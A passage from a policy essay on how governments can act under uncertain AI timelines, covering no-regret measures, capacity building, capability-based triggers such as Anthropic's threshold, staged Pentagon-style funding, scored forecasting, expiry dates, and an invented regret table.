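A wide range is also easy to misuse. Ord expects many ministers to hear that experts cannot rule out their preferred date and to plan for that date alone. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other officials may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AI is already changing the world. An agency could discourage both habits by requiring each proposal to include what it would achieve in every period. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily.

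### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is worth taking whether the technology comes early, late or never. Testing AI models is an example, because the tests give information about products already on sale. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, defends this approach in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He guessed in 2025 that transformative AI would first appear between 2029 and 2035, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides. He wants much more confidence in a forecast before recommending a costly policy than before changing his own plans, because a law affects millions of people and is hard to undo. When critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard tradeoffs, Ball answered that this was the right posture for now.

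America Makes, the 3D printing institute, was close to a no-regret measure. But its effect on the industry remains unproven, and small, safe measures may often have small effects.

The label "no-regret" is easy to apply too broadly. Supporters of data center construction can call it no-regret because people already use AI, but a utility's customers would regret paying for a power plant if the data center that was its main user closed. A measure deserves the label only if the people who pay for it would still accept the cost in the worst case for them.

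No-regret measures may also be too weak. If AI that can replace human researchers arrives in 2027, a government might need emergency limits on training, which would be a damaging mistake if such AI were decades away. Those limits are a bet on a short timeline, worth making only if early arrival is likely enough to justify the risk of that damage. A reader of Ball's essay added that caution also commits a government to a path, because it cannot go back and act in a period it has missed. Ball predicts that AI politics will grow coarser and more populist, so a law he would rather postpone may be harder to write well later.

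### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on becoming able to regulate well. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at LawAI, a legal research group. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it.
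3. A technology with so many military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

If all four hold, a government that waits for proof will start too late, but detailed rules written now will probably be wrong. Winter and Bullock want AI companies to report test results and security measures to a government office and to publish their safety policies. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing of models, better defenses against theft and much better pay for technical staff.

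Such capacity has grown unevenly. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, and Burnham could consult the institute before his November announcement. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. One election was enough to remove even this small requirement.

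Winter and Bullock would accept almost any expense, because even a 5% chance of helping with such a large change would justify the money. Like other arguments based on very large losses, this one gives no way to rank the measures it would justify. Money may also not be the main constraint. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important factor, and AI companies can pay many times a government salary.

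Critics can also say that keeping options open excuses inaction. An official could fund a testing institute every year on those grounds and never use what it finds. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being enough, but they describe that point only in general terms, as when transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. Without a more specific sign, a government can always decide that the time has not come.

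Some people have the opposite worry, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They point to the Pentagon, which in their view punished Anthropic over a contract dispute by abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries.

### Triggers tied to measured capability

A trigger turns a vague promise to act later into a specific one by setting a measurement, a threshold, an action and who does the measuring. Triggers can also scale a policy back. For example, Congress could end a crash program if the best AI models made no measured progress on long tasks for 18 months.

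Ball set a personal trigger in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. He said publicly that he would reconsider if AI models learned to reflect on their reasoning, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI then released o1, and after a few weeks he concluded that it had this ability. A year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53. The trigger worked, but he alone judged whether the condition held, and changing his position had little downside for him.

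Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company decided in November that it had met this threshold. An amended prospectus for its share offering said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. On November 9, the company wrote in a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

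There is a good case for counting expected progress, because confirming a speed-up takes time. If a company needs three months to confirm one and six more to strengthen its safeguards, the stronger safeguards arrive nine months after it crossed the threshold. If progress has doubled in speed, those nine months contain 18 months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic may have had such a delay. The July models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold came four months before the company's announcement, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

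A policy trigger that counts expected AI progress depends on a forecast, and the forecaster may have an interest in the result. A company may want to look close to a breakthrough when it is selling shares and far from one when it faces restrictions. The 2013 biofuel ruling addressed a similar problem by requiring the EPA to predict production neutrally instead of choosing a figure that might encourage the industry.

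A neutral forecast should be enough to start cheap, reversible steps such as extra testing and tighter security. Measured progress is a better basis for expensive restrictions, unless the danger would be severe before anyone could measure it. A company should also need measured evidence to relax a safeguard, since it could easily use a hopeful forecast to justify doing so.

Because companies hold most of the data, they can argue that a trigger has not been met. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on what the company removed. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The threshold also requires someone to decide how much of the speed-up AI caused. The estimates of 1.9 for the whole speed-up and 1.7 for AI's part are close enough to two that a company could report in good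 faith that it had or had not reached the threshold. Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, which will leave more room for argument.

The promised action can also weaken. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and later replaced that promise. By June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, the company supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. This is understandable, because a developer that stops alone may hand its lead to a rival, but it means that a government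 should not count on a voluntary trigger to stop anyone. An action that would set a developer back needs a law or an agreement that also binds its competitors.

### Staged funding and the maturity law

Under staged funding, a government pays for one step at a time and funds the next only after seeing the evidence. This avoids paying for the later steps of a failed program but takes longer. The arithmetic is the same as for the early vaccine doses. If a $10 billion program has a 30% chance of working, and a $1 billion first stage would reveal whether it works, staging is the better choice unless delaying a working technology would cost more than $21 billion (70% of the remaining $9 billion, divided by 30%).

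In January 2006 Congress made a version of staging compulsory for the Pentagon's largest weapons programs. Before a program could begin full engineering development, at a decision called Milestone B, a senior official had to certify, among other requirements, that its technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment (U.S. Code, *Major defense acquisition programs*, 2016). This corresponds to readiness level 6. Officials could waive the requirements for critical national security reasons, but the program's budget documents then had to state prominently that it had not fully satisfied them.

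Congress removed the certification in December 2024, so the law no longer requires anyone to vouch for the technology. Under the current U.S. Code, the official confirms only that a list of factors, including demonstrated technology, "were considered" in the decision. An official can therefore find the technology immature and still approve the program. Congress also deleted the waiver and the warning in budget documents. The official must still ensure that there is enough information to start development, and must send Congress a written record within 15 days.

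Several GAO comparisons support the old rule. As early as 2007, GAO had found much smaller cost increases in programs that began with mature technology. In another analysis, GAO compared programs that followed particular design and testing steps with programs that did not:

| Step | Unit cost growth with it | Unit cost growth without it | Schedule growth with it | Schedule growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
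| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| At least 90% of drawings by the detailed design review | −5.5% | 45.1% | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Test of a complete prototype by the detailed design review | Not listed | Not listed | 13.3% | 43.2% |

As with the comparisons of mature and immature technology, easier programs may account for part of these gaps. The results for research programs are more mixed. *An Analysis of Science and Technology Program Performance* found that those with mature technology were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth.

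The Pentagon has endorsed the practices behind these figures for at least two decades but uses them only sporadically, according to Defense One (2022). GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) explained that when a weapon's requirements were inflexible, its managers had little choice but to accept immature technology and hope it would improve.

Programs have avoided the checks in several ways. GAO reported that the Navy's Air and Missile Defense Radar entered development on a waiver, without the required design review. In 2009, the Pentagon approved production of equipment left over from Future Combat Systems after tests that used substitute radios. GAO found that the approving official did not make improvements a condition of buying more. Other programs use the fast-track route, where Pentagon policy does not clearly require mature technology. In July 2026, GAO recommended that the policy clearly require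 it or have programs develop immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

Staging the AGI program that the U.S.-China Commission proposed would mean starting with small contracts spread across several technical approaches, as Operation Warp Speed spread its money across vaccine platforms. Larger contracts would follow only after outside testers had seen the systems do realistic work. Agreeing on what counts as realistic would be hard, because AGI has no test setting equivalent to a harbor or a battlefield. High scores on tasks with checkable answers would not show that an AI could run a hospital ward or a research laboratory.

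### Independent forecasters who keep score

A government can also ask people who don't need the money for the dates, then score what they say. The Brier score makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but reports q, the average score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability q, so the forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting q = p. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 60%.

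GAO has found that independent cost estimates are generally more reliable, and the Pentagon's independent cost group estimated the cost of Future Combat Systems more accurately than the Army did. But superforecasters, who were independent and had a good record, still badly underestimated both the Covid-19 vaccines and AI's progress in mathematics. Their vaccine forecast improved sharply within months, so an agency would gain more from regular updates than from a single report.

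Forecasters can inflate their scores by choosing easy questions. Giving a prize only for first place encourages extreme guesses, since cautious forecasters seldom win. An agency can also consult several panels and publish only the forecast that agrees with it. It could prevent this by naming the panel and the questions before it sees any answers.

AI timelines pose a further problem because nobody can score a forecast about 2035 in time for next year's budget. The Pentagon's AI futures committee could start with shorter-range questions, such as the probability that AI agents will complete 60% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI by the end of June 2027. The figure for October 2026 was 46%. After a few rounds, the committee would know whose short-range forecasts to trust and who consistently expects progress too early or too late, though a good short-range record would not prove that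 someone can forecast ten years ahead.

### Expiry dates and required reviews

An expiry date ends a policy unless lawmakers renew it, and a required review makes officials decide whether to change it. Without such measures, a policy can rest on old assumptions for years. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it exaggerates how much costs had fallen. But Winter and Bullock point out that California would have had to pass another bill to update the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it by regulation.

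The European Union's AI Act includes reviews and lets regulators update many of its details, but its core definitions are fixed. Its rules for the most powerful systems apply to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on the legal duties that come with it.

An expiry date that is too far away does not make a policy cautious. In June 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A later version shortened the ban to five years, and the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. The ten-year ban would have lasted until 2035. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord discusses, was a 63% chance that AI would match top experts during the current presidential term or the next, both of which end before 2035.

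Officials can also delay a review or design it to be easy to pass. EPA revised the biofuel volumes six months before the schedule ended, and the Pentagon's criteria for reviewing Future Combat Systems were mostly counts of deliverables. When Strategic Computing closed in 1993, nobody in government had to account for what it had achieved.

In the United States, a useful AI law with an expiry date could lapse just because Congress was too busy to renew it. Only 27 bills became law in 2023. Whether a law expires by default should depend on which is worse, losing a useful law or keeping a bad one. Money for a crash program should stop unless Congress renews it, because a late or pointless program is expensive. Rules that require companies to report incidents cost little and should continue unless Congress repeals them. Both need reviews at least once a year, given how far forecasts moved during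 2026.

### An invented example

Suppose a government must choose between a crash program, waiting, and staged action, meaning modest spending that grows if tests show progress. The table gives invented losses, on a scale where 100 is the worst. "Strong AI" means AI that can replace the best human researchers.

| Policy | Strong AI by 2028 | Between 2029 and 2035 | After 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
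| Crash program | 10 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Staged action | 35 | 30 | 25 | 25 |

A policy's regret is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss available for a given arrival date of strong AI. If strong AI comes by 2028, the best choice is the crash program, with a loss of 10. Waiting has a loss of 100, so its regret is 90. Staged action never has a regret above 25, whatever the date.

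The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by the probability of its date. The next table shows this calculation for three forecasts, with the probabilities in the same order as the dates above.

| Forecast | Crash program | Waiting | Staged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 57 | 46 | 30 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 29 | 78 | 33 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 89.5 | 11 | 26.25 |

Staged action is best under the uncertain forecast, and the crash program and waiting are each best under a confident one. With these losses, the crash program beats staged action only if the chance of strong AI by 2028 is above about 55%, even if strong AI is otherwise certain to arrive between 2029 and 2035. Someone who sees a 20% chance of strong AI by 2028 should wait only if they also see more than a 60% chance that it arrives after 2045.

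The example gives no probability to the years from 2036 to 2045. It treats the arrival date of strong AI as independent of the policy, although a crash program might bring it forward. It measures wasted money and loss of control over AI on a single scale, though many people would refuse to compare them. It also has the government choose only once, when a real government could change course. Comparing options by their largest regret ignores probability, so it favors staged action even for someone who is nearly certain that strong AI is decades away.

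The most questionable number is the loss of 35 for staged action if strong AI comes by 2028, which depends on the program growing quickly enough to help. If the program grew too slowly and the loss were 80, staged action would still be narrowly the best option under the first forecast, with an expected loss of 43.5 against 46 for waiting. But its largest regret would rise to 70, and under the second forecast its expected loss would be 64.5, against 29 for the crash program.

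There is a serious possibility that AI will advance too quickly for a program funded in stages to keep up. After METR's study, Mowshowitz wrote that a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. Congress normally sets budgets once a year, so a program could still be in its first stage when the decisive advance came. Congress could approve the later stages in advance and have the money released when test results reach a set threshold, so the program would wait only for the tests and not for the next budget. It could also overlap the stages, as the vaccine makers did. An agency could hire staff, find sites and negotiate contracts for the next stage while outsiders tested the current one. If the tests failed, it would lose only that preparation.
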